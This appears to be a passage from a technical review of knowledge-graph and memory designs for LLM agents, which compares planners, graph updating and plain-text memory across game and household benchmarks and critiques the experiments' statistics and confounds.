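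The system also ran on a real robot. One person asked for an apple, and the robot set off for the fridge but took an apple it noticed on the kitchen counter. Another person then wanted a container for cereal. The robot had seen a mug, but the first person mentioned that the mug wasn't empty, so the robot fetched a bowl.

### Fixed rules with an updated state

Several later systems separate fixed rules from a changing state, as L3M+P does. *OntoPlan* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds a third part for the building. A fixed schema defines the kinds of things and relations, a static layer contains the rooms and their connections, and a dynamic layer contains the objects and their states. The planner's actions change only the dynamic layer.

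The schema also includes rules for deriving facts. If the robot carries a cup, for example, the system infers that the cup is in the same room as the robot. It doesn't need a new triple from an LLM each time the robot goes through a door, which removes one source of outdated edges. In one building, these rules expanded 2,908 stored triples to 19,394.

Nam and colleagues tested OntoPlan on 150 tasks in five buildings with up to 1,269 objects. One task was to open all closed doors except the one to the home office. With all three systems using GPT-4o, OntoPlan completed 89% of the tasks, SayPlan 27% and DELTA 13%. In SayPlan, an LLM writes the plan itself from part of a scene graph. DELTA used the same planner and initial domain file as OntoPlan, so a planner alone doesn't explain the gap. DELTA depends more on the LLM to prune the scene and break up the task correctly. The starting state came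 from the benchmark's annotations, so the test didn't measure how well an agent builds its graph from what it sees.

An LLM can also plan from a combination of fixed and changing memory. *ADM-Planner* (2026), a planner for robots that fetch and move things, keeps the map, the task rules and the robot's skills in static memory. Its dynamic memory records each relevant object's position, status, last update time and a confidence value. At each planning step, the LLM receives the static memory and a limited number of these records, excluding stale or finished ones. In *GraphThink* (2026), a fixed task graph limits which sub-tasks are possible, and a scene graph changes as the robot works. If a wrong relation gets into the scene graph, the error usually shows up when an action fails, and the system then updates the graph and plans again.

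### Planning with things nobody has found yet

OntoPlan assumes that the robot knows where everything is. At the start of a game the agent knows very little, and a planner that doesn't know where the key is finds no plan at all. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, solve this by giving the planner guesses it can test. The rules stay fixed, and a program writes a new problem file at every step:

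1. A small LLM turns the observation into triples, and a program discards those that don't fit the rule file.
2. If the goal requires something the agent hasn't found, the program adds a placeholder for it, such as "unknown key", in an imaginary place called limbo.
3. The program lists the places where the missing thing could be and gives each one a cost.
4. The planner searches for a cheap plan. It may use a special action that moves the key from limbo to the room where the player is standing, at that room's cost, unless the agent has already searched there.
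5. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan. The small LLM picks the matching command from the game's list, and the cycle starts again.

The cost of checking a place depends on how relevant it seems:

cost = 1 + 10 · max(0, 0.5 − score)

Contriever scores each candidate place by comparing a text containing the goal and the missing thing with a text containing the place and its neighbouring triples. A program then rescales the scores so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Suppose the key could be in the kitchen (score 1), the garden shed (0.3) or the bathroom (0). Checking these places has a cost of 1, 3 and 6 respectively, and walking adds 1 per room. If the kitchen is four rooms away and the shed is next door, the total cost is 5 for the kitchen and 4 for the shed, so the lowest-cost plan tries the shed first. The planner in MemPlan looks for a good plan,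 not necessarily the one with the lowest cost, so the costs only guide its search.

If the key isn't in the shed, the program marks the shed as searched, and the special action can't use the shed again. MemPlan treats this mark as permanent, so a misread observation can wrongly rule out a place for good, as Song and Hoehndorf point out. The same would happen if another person put the key in the shed after the agent had looked there.

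### What MemPlan achieved

Song and Hoehndorf compared MemPlan with AriGraph and competing methods on seven games in TextWorld, the platform Anokhin and colleagues used. MemPlan reached the maximum score in all seven. AriGraph had already done so in four, and had the most room to improve in the hardest cooking game, where it scored 0.65, and the tidying game, where it scored 0.79.

AriGraph and MemPlan differ in much more than their use of memory. AriGraph ran on a GPT-4 model from early 2024 and had no rule file. For MemPlan, GPT-5.1 wrote the rule files in advance from descriptions of the games. Five of the seven files were valid at once, and the other two after one round of corrections. The small LLM had also trained on 26,600 examples from cooking and treasure-hunt games. Six of the seven test games were of those two kinds, and only the tidying game was of a new kind. Song and Hoehndorf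 themselves warn against drawing broad conclusions from seven games.

Their sample problem file raises a more serious doubt. It comes from step 5 of a treasure hunt, with only three rooms marked as searched, yet it already lists the connections between all 12 rooms, which locked container holds the treasure, and which key opens what. Song and Hoehndorf describe these as facts from the agent's observations, but a player couldn't have seen them in five steps. If the agent also had this information in the test games, its task was much easier than AriGraph's.

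They also removed parts of the system, with three runs per game:

| Version | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full MemPlan | 1.00 | 31 |
| All places cost the same | 1.00 | 38 |
| No record of searched places | 0.64 | 60 |
| No placeholders | 0.27 | – |
| No trained LLM for reading and acting | 0.36 | 60 |

The costs from the graph saved about seven steps but weren't necessary to win. The placeholders mattered most, because without them the planner couldn't plan for things the agent hadn't seen.

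MemPlan also did well on larger benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, it completed all 134 episodes in 6.9 steps on average. GPT-5.1 with ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting, completed 98.5% in 10.9 steps. The gap was wider in the cooking benchmark Robotouille when actions took time to have an effect. There, MemPlan completed 41.3% and GPT-5.1 completed 24.7%. The rule file probably accounts for part of this lead.

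### Should a model or a planner make the plan?

The main argument for classical planners used to be that LLMs planned badly, but LLMs have improved. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models and planners the same 360 new problems with complete PDDL files. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. With all names replaced by random strings, Gemini still solved 231, so it doesn't depend much on recognising words like "truck" or "key". Stronger models have come out since.

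The results also varied by type of problem. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Planners often need only seconds on one processor core, while a large model needs a cluster of expensive chips. That difference matters for a household robot that replans every time someone moves a cup.

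Unlike a language model, a sound planner is guaranteed to return only plans that obey the rules, and a complete one is guaranteed to find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. MemPlan and L3M+P weaken these guarantees in practice because they leave facts out of the problem file. Both guarantees also apply only to the world as the files describe it. If (key, is on, table) is outdated, the planner will produce a valid plan for fetching a key that isn't there, and a wrong rule in the domain file leads to plans that fail every time.

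An LLM that reads triples is much more flexible. It can use a relation that nobody listed in advance, such as (brush, used for, painting), or an uncertain one, such as (John, could be, winner). It can also use common knowledge, such as that a toothbrush belongs in the bathroom, which a planner can use only if someone writes it down. L3M+P and OntoPlan therefore use an LLM to turn the request into a goal. OntoPlan can also ask a question when the request is unclear, such as when someone wants "the book I was reading yesterday" and the house has several books.

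An agent can get much of a planner's guarantee without a planner by checking its plans. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from a language model through VAL, a program that checks whether each action is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal. WALL-E 2.0 does something similar with the rules it has learned. The check takes little compute, but it needs the same complete set of rules that a planner would.

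## Do agents with updated graphs decide better?

An agent can build a good graph, plan from it, and still do no better than an agent with a simple list of notes, so researchers test the same agent with different kinds of memory on the same tasks. The main experiments tested AriGraph in text games and GraphMind in a grid world of locked rooms. The agent with a graph usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But the other agents had different kinds of memory, not the same graph without updates, so the results are better evidence for using graphs than for updating them.

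### One planner, several memories

Anokhin and colleagues tested AriGraph on three kinds of text game:

- In the treasure hunt, each key comes with a note that leads to the next locker, which holds the next key. The basic game has 12 rooms and 4 keys, and the hard one has 16 rooms and 5 keys.
- In the cleaning game, 11 objects in a nine-room house are in the wrong place, such as a toothbrush in the dining room. The agent gets a point for picking up a misplaced object and another for putting it where it belongs. It loses a point for moving an object that was already in the right place.
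- In the cooking game, the agent has to find a recipe, collect the ingredients and prepare each one exactly as the recipe says. A single wrong action ends the game.

Each agent had five attempts at a game, and its score is the average of its best three. A score of 1.0 means it completed the game in all three.

| Memory | Treasure hunt | Treasure hunt, hard | Cooking | Cooking, hard | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
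| AriGraph | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| AriGraph without past observations | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Full history | 0.47 | – | 0.18 | – | 0.05 |
| Running summary | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Similarity search | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Simulacra | 0.40 | – | 0.30 | – | 0.70 |
| Reflexion | 0.93 | – | 1.0 | – | 0.27 |
| Average human player | 0.96 | – | 0.32 | – | 0.59 |

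Players of the basic treasure hunt get one point for each key and one for the treasure, so three runs are worth 15 points. AriGraph got all 15, while similarity search got five, which is fewer than two keys per run on average. Only Reflexion came close to AriGraph there and in cooking, but it had an unfair advantage because a Reflexion agent that fails a game writes down what went wrong and then plays the same game again.

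Averaging the best three of five runs inflates the score of any agent whose results vary between runs. An agent that completes a game 60% of the time and otherwise scores zero would average 0.86 under this rule, and would get a perfect 1.0 about two times in three. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would average 0.33. The rule can't explain a gap as wide as 15 points against five, but it could easily hide differences between agents that both score near 1.0.

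Besides a memory, AriGraph gave the agent travel commands and a list of unexplored exits. The list explains little of AriGraph's lead in the basic treasure hunt and cooking game, because the agent without the list was still far ahead of agents with any other memory except Reflexion. Anokhin and colleagues report no separate test of the travel commands.

The weak results with a full history are probably due more to the model than to the method. At step 150, the full-history prompt was about 14,000 tokens long, compared with 6,000 for AriGraph. That was enough to confuse a GPT-4 model from early 2024, but current models can work with much longer texts. Building and using the graph also takes a capable model. With LLaMA-3-70B, a weaker open model, AriGraph scored 0.47 in the treasure hunt, the same as GPT-4 with the full history.

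### When old observations help

Without episodic memory, the stored text of past observations, AriGraph's score fell from 1.0 to 0.64 in the basic cooking game and from 1.0 to 0.45 in the hard one. A recipe may say to dice a carrot and then fry it. The agent reads this once and needs the exact wording many steps later, in another room. Short triples can easily lose a detail or the order of the steps, and one mistake ends the game. The recipe never changes, so the old text stays correct.

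In the cleaning game, the agent scored 0.92 without its past observations and 0.79 with them, a difference of about three points per run out of a possible 22. Anokhin and colleagues attribute this to the game, where filtering out old locations matters more than keeping every detail. Once the agent has carried the toothbrush to the bathroom, the graph has the new place, but the old text still puts the toothbrush in the dining room. The scores of the other memories fit this explanation. The full history, which contains every old location, scored 0.05. Simulacra, which has no graph but favours recent memories, scored 0.70, close to the complete AriGraph.

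This is the best evidence from these games that keeping facts current helps an agent make better decisions, but it is indirect because no agent in the cleaning game had a graph that kept outdated triples.

Anokhin and colleagues also tried NetHack, an adventure game set in a dungeon of many levels. They compared three agents, all using GPT-4o, with three runs each:

| What the agent receives | Score | Levels completed |
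|---|---|---|
| The current room only | 342 ± 109 | 3.7 |
| The current room, plus AriGraph | 593 ± 203 | 6.3 |
| Everything explored on the current level | 675 ± 130 | 7.3 |

The game wrote out the explored map for the last agent at every step, so the agent effectively had a perfect memory of the level. The graph closed about three quarters of the gap between no memory and this perfect memory. With only three runs and such large spreads, the true share could be much higher or lower.

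### GraphMind's larger worlds

Shin and colleagues compared GraphMind with two simpler versions of the agent, one with no memory and one with a flat list to which it added the objects it saw at every step, with their directions and distances. All three wrote plans in the same small set of instructions, and the same hand-coded program carried them out. The agent had to put one object next to another from a different room in the first task, and fetch a key and unlock a door elsewhere in the second. The table shows success rates in percent, over 30 runs for the small layouts and 36 for the two largest.

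| Task | Rooms | Model | Graph | Flat list | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put next to | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Put next to | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 90.0 | 73.3 |
| Put next to | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Put next to | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Open door | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Open door | 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 93.3 |
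| Open door | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Open door | 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 76.7 | 73.3 |
| Put next to | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 33.3 | – |
| Put next to | 49 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3 | 33.3 | – |

The graph made little difference with four rooms, where the flat list did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro by two runs out of 30. The graph and the flat list tied in three of the four door-opening tests. The graph clearly did better only at bringing two objects together in nine or more rooms. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and nine rooms, the gap of 30 points is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. With 49 rooms, the gap is 50 points, or about five standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain.

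The number of rooms is not a good measure of difficulty, though, and the largest layouts, with 49 rooms, may have been no harder to solve than those with 16. The agent with the graph succeeded slightly more often in 49 rooms than in 16 and took fewer steps, 157 on average instead of 190. Both agents with the flat list succeeded a third of the time. These tests didn't include a no-memory agent, so it isn't clear how much the flat list helped.

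With Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine rooms, the agent did worse with the flat list than without it. Shin and colleagues describe a layout with two green doors where the list misled the agent into mistaking one for the other. The agent planned to walk straight towards the green key and drop the ball there, although the route went through other doors. It also kept returning to squares it had already explored.

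A list that named the room for each object might have avoided this mistake. But the flat-list agent skips three of GraphMind's four modules, the ones that track rooms and their contents, so the comparison measures the value of this tracking as well as the value of storing the results in a graph.

The extra work also uses more tokens. Shin and colleagues put GraphMind's total at about 1.6 times that of the flat list, after accounting for its fewer steps. This counts only one of the five votes on whether the agent has changed rooms. With all five, the total is about four times as high.

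### The missing test

No published experiment seems to compare the updated graph of an agent exploring a game world with a frozen copy of it, keeping everything else equal. This may be partly because AriGraph and GraphMind start with an empty graph. Freezing it at the start would leave the agent with no memory, which is roughly what GraphMind's no-memory version tests. A more useful control would freeze the graph once the agent has explored the house, or let the agent add facts but never remove any.

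The household simulation by Agarwal and colleagues comes close to this because one of its agents planned from its starting graph without any updates. But the agents that did update their graphs learned about each change from a sentence, so they never had to notice changes themselves.

A robot has to do that with a camera. *LookPlanGraph* (Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) started every planner with the same kind of prebuilt graph of a house, then moved objects in half of the tasks. The paper's own agent keeps the rooms and furniture but marks every movable object as unseen. To check what is on a table, it takes a picture, and a vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) lists the objects there. The agent then replaces the objects it remembered on that table with the ones in the picture. The results table shows the share of tasks completed in two simulators, with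 the best planner that never updated its graph in the first column.

| Simulator and model | Best planner with a fixed graph | LookPlanGraph | LookPlanGraph with perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 90B | 39% | 60% | 92% |
| VirtualHome, GPT-4o | 48% | 52% | 86% |
| OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 90B | 27% | 35% | 74% |
| OmniGibson, GPT-4o | 40% | 42% | 71% |

A planner that relies on an old graph should fail whenever someone has moved an object it needs, so it can complete only about half of these tasks. With GPT-4o in VirtualHome, the best such planner completed 48%. LookPlanGraph, which updates its graph, could in principle complete all of them, but it completed only four percentage points more. One major obstacle was image recognition, as GPT-4o turned a picture into a fully correct piece of graph only 44% of the time. With perfect recognition, updating gave a large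 advantage in both simulators.

The planners with a fixed graph wrote a complete plan in advance, while LookPlanGraph chose one action at a time. Onishchenko and colleagues therefore tested the combined effect of updating the graph and replanning during the task.

ReAct acts step by step and keeps its whole history in the prompt instead of a graph. With perfect recognition and GPT-4o, it completed 34% of the tasks in VirtualHome and 66% in OmniGibson, while LookPlanGraph completed 86% and 71%. ReAct often searched similar places, such as one drawer after another, without using what it knew about the house.

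On a separate set of household tasks in which nobody moved anything, LookPlanGraph did about as well as the planners with the complete graph. In its office tasks, success fell from 62% to 51% when the agent no longer knew objects' previous locations, so an old location is a useful first guess even for an agent that checks it.

The closest tests for rules are Lee and colleagues' Minecraft experiments, which compared corrected and uncorrected recipe graphs. The uncorrected graph still changed somewhat, because an agent that obtained an item replaced the stored recipe with the materials it had just used up.

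Other experiments compare a graph that only grows with one that also drops old entries. In *EvoGraph-Mem*, the system that stores lessons from past tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 26% on planning problems when the system could only add lessons and 34% when it could also archive harmful or outdated ones. The complete version, which can also rewrite lessons, scored 31%, so more editing was not always better.

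In *Hierarchical Graph Memory for LLM Agents with Path-level Localization and Rewrite* (2026), updating single relations helped on one type of conflict between facts but hurt so much on the other that the average fell below that of a memory that only adds information.

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Experience to Strategy*, use a method that could supply the missing control. Their graph links past questions to the steps an agent took and to pieces of advice drawn from them. To find out whether a piece of advice is useful, the system attempts a question once with it and once without, and computes

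ΔR = R_with − R_without

where R is the reward for the answer. If ΔR is positive, the system strengthens the edges leading to that advice, and if it is negative, it weakens them. The researchers used this for question answering, and what they adjusted was the strength of edges, not facts. But one could compare an updated and an outdated graph in the same way, by running the same task twice from the same starting point and subtracting.

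### Two kinds of graph in earlier text games

Before LLM agents, researchers used both fixed and changing graphs in text-game agents trained with reinforcement learning. In TextWorld Commonsense, a benchmark from 2020, an agent must tidy a house. Agents could draw on ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday knowledge that stays the same during play. GATA, an agent from Adhikari and colleagues, instead learned to build a graph of the current game and update it at every step.

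ConceptNet, a graph fixed in advance, records that toothbrushes belong in the bathroom, but not that a particular toothbrush is now in the dining room. A graph built during play can record where that toothbrush is, but won't contain the general fact unless a game mentions it. An agent that tidies a house needs both kinds of fact, so comparing the two graphs wouldn't show whether fixed or updated graphs are better in general. AriGraph's cleaning game resembles TextWorld Commonsense, but has many more rooms and objects. In that game, GPT-4 supplies the everyday knowledge and the graph supplies the locations.

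Anokhin and colleagues compared AriGraph with the best published results for GATA and two later agents on four levels of a simpler cooking game. AriGraph did better on every level, especially the harder ones. GPT-4 with the full history solved only the two easiest levels, which have one room and one ingredient.

This is a weak test of the graphs, because the older agents had to learn to play from reward, while GPT-4 already knew a lot about kitchens. The LLM agents were also told which appliance to use for each kind of cooking, which the older agents had to work out. In addition, the LLM agents played only three random games per level.

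### Does the structure help, or only the content?

An agent with a graph may do well because of the facts it has stored, whether or not they are stored as a graph. SPRING's notes and Optimus-1's recipes show that having the right rules matters, but neither was tested against the same facts in another form. *Ontology-Grounded Project Memory for Coding Agents* (Adam, 2026) came closer to that comparison.

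A coding agent needs to know why a software project is the way it is. Adam's system, MOOSEDev, stores design decisions, lessons and constraints as records in a graph. Each record has a type, a status and links to other records, for example when a new decision replaces an old one. To test the system, Adam stored the documentation of an open-source tool as 835 records, then wrote out the same content as plain text and ran an ordinary keyword search over it.

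He scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that were returned. On questions whose answer is a set of records, the graph scored 0.90 and the flat text 0.34. On a private project, the scores were 0.94 and 0.25.

A search that returns a fixed number of results can't list a set larger than that number. If 122 records belong in the answer and the search returns ten, all correct, it has found 8% of the set and its F1 is 0.15. It also can't show that something is missing, for example that no record gives a reason for some decision. A graph query can go through every record of a type, but listing the 122 records took between 78,000 and 167,000 tokens, compared with about 35,000 for looking up a few.

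For questions that only required finding a relevant record, the graph had no advantage. It scored 0.82, and Mem0, a memory system that Adam ran without a graph, scored between 0.67 and 0.90. The two also scored the same when the complete answer had only two items.

Replaced decisions were a harder test for plain text. The graph returned the current decision in all 40 trials because its lookup is designed to leave out replaced records. In one case, the old record matched the question better than the new one, and the agent using plain text gave the current answer in only one of 13 trials. A status label in the text would not have fixed the ranking, but a search that filtered by status might have. Adam changed both the form of the facts and the search method, so his test doesn't fully separate their effects. He also works for the company that makes the system, although he describes the errors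 that nearly gave it a false 20-point win.

All these tests consisted of questions. In daily use at Adam's company, coding agents cited a relevant record unprompted 71 times in 21 days. In 38 other cases, the memory returned something unhelpful or lacked information it should have contained.

Turning text into a graph can also lose information. *Selective Forgetting* compared a graph built from conversation records with a search that returned the five most similar pieces of the original text. The same LLM wrote the answers in both cases.

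| Type of question | Questions | Graph | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the user said | 70 | 77% | 93% |
| Something the assistant said | 56 | 61% | 91% |
| The user's preferences | 30 | 23% | 37% |
| Facts that had changed | 78 | 51% | 59% |
| Facts from several conversations | 133 | 40% | 44% |

Answers based on the graph were correct for 51% of these 367 questions, compared with 63% for answers based on plain text. The gap was smallest for questions that require information from several conversations, where links between facts should help most. It was largest for questions about what the assistant had said, probably because a short triple keeps little of a long answer. The result is more convincing because it is unfavorable to the researchers' own system.

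*Memanto* (2026) argues against graphs in general. A system that writes a graph has to decide which relations to store before it knows the question, and it loses whatever doesn't fit them. Storing the text and searching it precisely keeps everything and leaves the reasoning to the model. The paper cites Mem0's own test, in which adding a graph improved results by only about 2%. Memanto relies on a particular search engine, so its developers have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound for questions about a single passage.

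AriGraph avoids part of this loss by keeping the observations beside the triples. It also helps when the documents never change. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from several passages, GPT-4 answered 33.5% exactly right with all the text in its prompt and 45% with AriGraph, the same score it got when the prompt contained only the passages needed. Since no facts changed, the gain must come from finding the right passages and leaving out the rest. Some of AriGraph's lead in the games may also come from this.

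### Does a long prompt now do as well?

If a graph mainly helps a model find things, better models should need it less. *EMemBench* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory on 15 text games and a version of Crafter played from images. Each agent played a game, and a program then wrote about 80 questions on what had happened to that agent and computed the correct answers from the game's records. Typical questions were how many swords the agent had at step 120, or in which direction the nearest lake was at step 103.

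The memories included A-MEM, which stores notes and links related ones but is not a knowledge graph with labelled relations. The baseline kept the whole episode in the prompt.

| Model | Whole episode in the prompt | Linked notes (A-MEM) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.8% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7% | 49.9% |

The notes helped both open models in the text games but made no difference overall to GPT-5.1, a much stronger model from late 2025. In the game with images, GPT-5.1 did slightly better with the whole episode (43.8%) than with the notes (42.1%).

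The totals were equal, but the results differed widely by kind of question. On single facts, GPT-5.1 got 76.7% right from the whole episode and only 51.4% from the notes, since a search can miss a fact that the full episode would include. On spatial questions it did better from the notes, with 46.0% right against 34.5% from the episode. It also did better from the notes on trick questions about things that never happened, such as "When did the agent first find a diamond?" when it never found one.

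Even people who could consult the record of their own game answered only 65.6% of such questions correctly within the time limit, so the scores are better than they look.

Li and colleagues did not test AriGraph or any other graph with labelled relations, so a graph built for spatial information might have done better on the spatial questions. The episodes lasted at most 200 steps, short enough to fit easily in a prompt, and the test measured recall after the game, not how well the agent played. The test therefore supports only the claim that a strong model can do without a separate memory when its history is short. The evidence on plain notes files is mixed. Wu and Zhu's group found that agents with files for their own notes improved in Crafter, but in Adam's test an agent that searched ordinary documentation files scored at most 0.12 on the questions that required complete sets, absences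 or replaced decisions.

### A structured memory without a graph

An agent can also organize its knowledge without a graph. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player collects cards and fights a series of battles with them. People win about 16% of games at the lowest of its 11 difficulty levels. The agent runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its prompts never include a transcript of its earlier moves. For each important decision, a program assembles a new prompt of about 5,000 tokens from five parts: standing instructions, the legal actions, the relevant game rules, summaries of past games, and strategy guides for the situation.

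Cheng and colleagues played ten games with each version at the lowest difficulty. Nothing in the memory changed during these games.

| Version | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no guides or summaries | 3 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 |
| With strategy guides written by people | 6 |
| With strategy guides filled in from templates | 6 |
| With guides written by people and summaries of past games | 6 |

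The strategy guides seem to help, but an increase from three wins to six could easily be luck. If the guides had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 37% of the time. Pooling all the versions with guides against all those without only lowers that probability to about 15%. If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, researchers would need roughly 40 games per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The summaries of past games added no wins.

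In a further test, some agents updated their guides and summaries after each game. Agents moved up a level after a win and repeated the same level after a loss. The highest level attempted was 6 to 8 for agents that updated their memory and 2 to 4 for those that didn't. Of the game experiments, this one comes closest to comparing a changing memory with a fixed one, but the updates happened only between games. Since a loss never moves an agent down, the highest level it attempts also depends on how many games it plays and on luck.

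Stored strategy may also suit only the model that produced it. When Cheng and colleagues gave the guides and summaries from Gemini's games to two other models, the average score of Qwen 3.6 27B rose from 14.6 to 26.9, but that of DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its games.

The researchers also ran two publicly available agents that send the model a growing transcript at every step. Both used the same Gemini model, and both lost all five of their games. In one run, the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. These agents also differed from AgenticSTS in many other ways, including how many moves they made per decision, and one kept sending invalid actions to the game. Even without guides or summaries, AgenticSTS won three games out of ten, so a large part of the gap must come from something other than those guides and summaries. Cheng and colleagues left for later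 work a test of a growing transcript inside their own system, with everything else the same.

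## What happens when the graph is wrong, outdated or too large?

In the household tests of LookPlanGraph, updating the graph helped the robot much more when it recognised objects perfectly. An updated graph is less useful when the updates are less accurate. Shin and colleagues measured this accuracy for GraphMind, their grid-world agent, by comparing its graph with a true graph taken from the game, which records where everything is.

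### Counting the mistakes

They used graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that would turn the agent's graph into the true one. A change adds or removes a node or an edge, or corrects a label. Suppose the true graph of the small house has four nodes (hall, kitchen, cellar and key) and three edges:

- (kitchen, is next to, hall)
- (cellar, is below, hall)
- (key, is in, kitchen)

The agent's graph has the first two edges right, but it places the key in the hall and contains a fourth room, next to the kitchen, that doesn't exist. Correcting the graph takes at least four changes: deleting the false room's edge, deleting the false room, deleting (key, is in, hall) and adding (key, is in, kitchen). The distance is therefore 4.

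Edit distance counts every change equally, but an agent looking for the key suffers from the two mistakes about it and may never notice the spare room. Two graphs with the same edit distance can therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

The measure also needs a true graph that uses the same vocabulary. Anokhin and colleagues did not measure AriGraph's accuracy because an LLM can express the same facts with synonyms or with differently arranged triples. Each difference would increase the distance without making the graph any worse.

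When asked to put one object next to another, GraphMind succeeded in 98.1% of runs when its graph was highly accurate, and in none when the graph's distance from the correct one passed 20. Successful runs had an average distance of 3.6 with four rooms and 3.3 with nine, while failed runs averaged 30.0 and 16.9. These averages match the runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where only one of the 30 four-room runs failed, so the 30.0 comes from a single run.

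### Does a bad graph cause the failure?

A bad graph can lead to bad plans, but a hard layout could also cause errors in both. A run that goes badly also lasts longer, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes in the graph.

Some layouts are harder than others, even without a graph to mislead the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent without any memory did much worse with nine rooms than with four. But in successful runs, the graphs were as accurate with nine rooms as with four, so a large layout doesn't have to produce a bad graph.

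A good graph isn't enough for success either. Shin and colleagues ran the same task with either a hand-coded program or an LLM as the actor, which carries out the plan.

| Rooms | Model | Distance, program | Success, program | Distance, LLM | Success, LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.5 | 97% | 5.3 | 20% |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.8 | 67% | 6.8 | 20% |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.2 | 83% | 8.9 | 13% |
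| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0 | 70% | 9.2 | 10% |

With Flash and nine rooms, the graph was slightly better when the LLM acted than when the program did, but the success rate was less than a third as high. With the program acting in four rooms, Pro built better graphs than Flash but succeeded less often.

Isolating the graph's effect would require changing only the graph, for example by adding a false room to a correct graph halfway through a run. Each layout was run three times, so a simpler check would be to compare runs with accurate and inaccurate graphs within the same layout. The LookPlanGraph tests came closer to such an experiment. Perfect recognition gave the agent correct updates, and it then completed far more tasks. Bad graphs therefore probably cause failures, but the drop from 98.1% to 0% likely exaggerates how many.

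### From a turn on the spot to a wrong route

GraphMind's typical mistake was to take a room it already knew for a new one. The mistake starts small and then passes through the rest of the system:

1. The agent turns around, and the LLM that checks for a change of room concludes that it has gone through a door. The LLM also has to name the door, so it picks one.
2. The next LLM call compares the view with the rooms around the agent's last position. It has just learned that the agent left its room, so it may decide that none of them fits and create a new one.
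3. The graph now has a false room behind a real door, and another call files the visible objects under it. A red ball may be in the graph twice.
4. The planner asks for the way to the red ball. The search returns the route through the fewest doors, and that route may lead to the false room.
5. The actor walks through the door correctly and arrives somewhere the graph doesn't expect. The next comparison then starts from the wrong room.

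The last step makes this worse than a misplaced ball because the agent works out each new position from the previous one. The distance also grows quickly, since a false room with three objects adds at least five changes (the room, its connection and three edges for its contents). A handful of such rooms takes the distance past 20.

Shin and colleagues observed that, when the program is the actor, an error usually duplicates one room in the graph and leaves the other connections intact, so a later plan can still bring the agent back on course.

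Using an LLM as the actor makes such errors more likely. When it carries out an instruction wrongly, the agent has to try again, and each attempt produces more views to record in the graph. If every update had a 1% chance of creating a false room, the chance of at least one false room would be 37% after 46 updates and 63% after 100. The measurements only partly fit this explanation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the graphs were clearly worse when the LLM acted in four rooms, but with Flash the differences were within the margin of error.

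The majority vote of five calls corrects occasional errors in step 1, but it doesn't cover the choice of room in step 2 or the filing of objects in step 3. It also doesn't correct a false room already in the graph, and GraphMind has no module that merges two rooms.

A simple rule would prevent many of these errors. In this game an agent can change rooms only by stepping forward through a door, so a program could reject any change of room after a turn, or after a step with no door ahead.

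### Missing facts and wrong manuals

A graph fixed before play can be wrong from the start, although it can't gain a false room during a game. The simplest error is a missing fact. The Crafter notes from SPRING omit the quantities of material needed, which *SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that reused the notes, gives as two pieces of wood for a table and eight stones for a furnace. The notes came from a research paper that wasn't written as a manual, as *AgentKit* (2024) explains, and a first-time player could hardly complete the game without experimenting.

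An LLM that writes the rules from its own knowledge makes more kinds of mistakes. Lee and colleagues analysed the recipes that Qwen had guessed for 75 Minecraft items for their agent XENON. They found that 57% of the recipes included an unnecessary ingredient and 57% omitted a required one. Quantities were off by two on average, and were more often too low than too high.

An unnecessary ingredient in the graph slows the agent but doesn't stop it, unless the ingredient doesn't exist. A missing ingredient, or too little of the right one, makes the attempt fail. An agent following the initial graph could not obtain 51 of the 67 items in the test. After 400 practice games, XENON had the right recipes for about half of the 51. An agent that never revised its guesses had the right recipes for a quarter, as did one that asked the LLM to correct itself.

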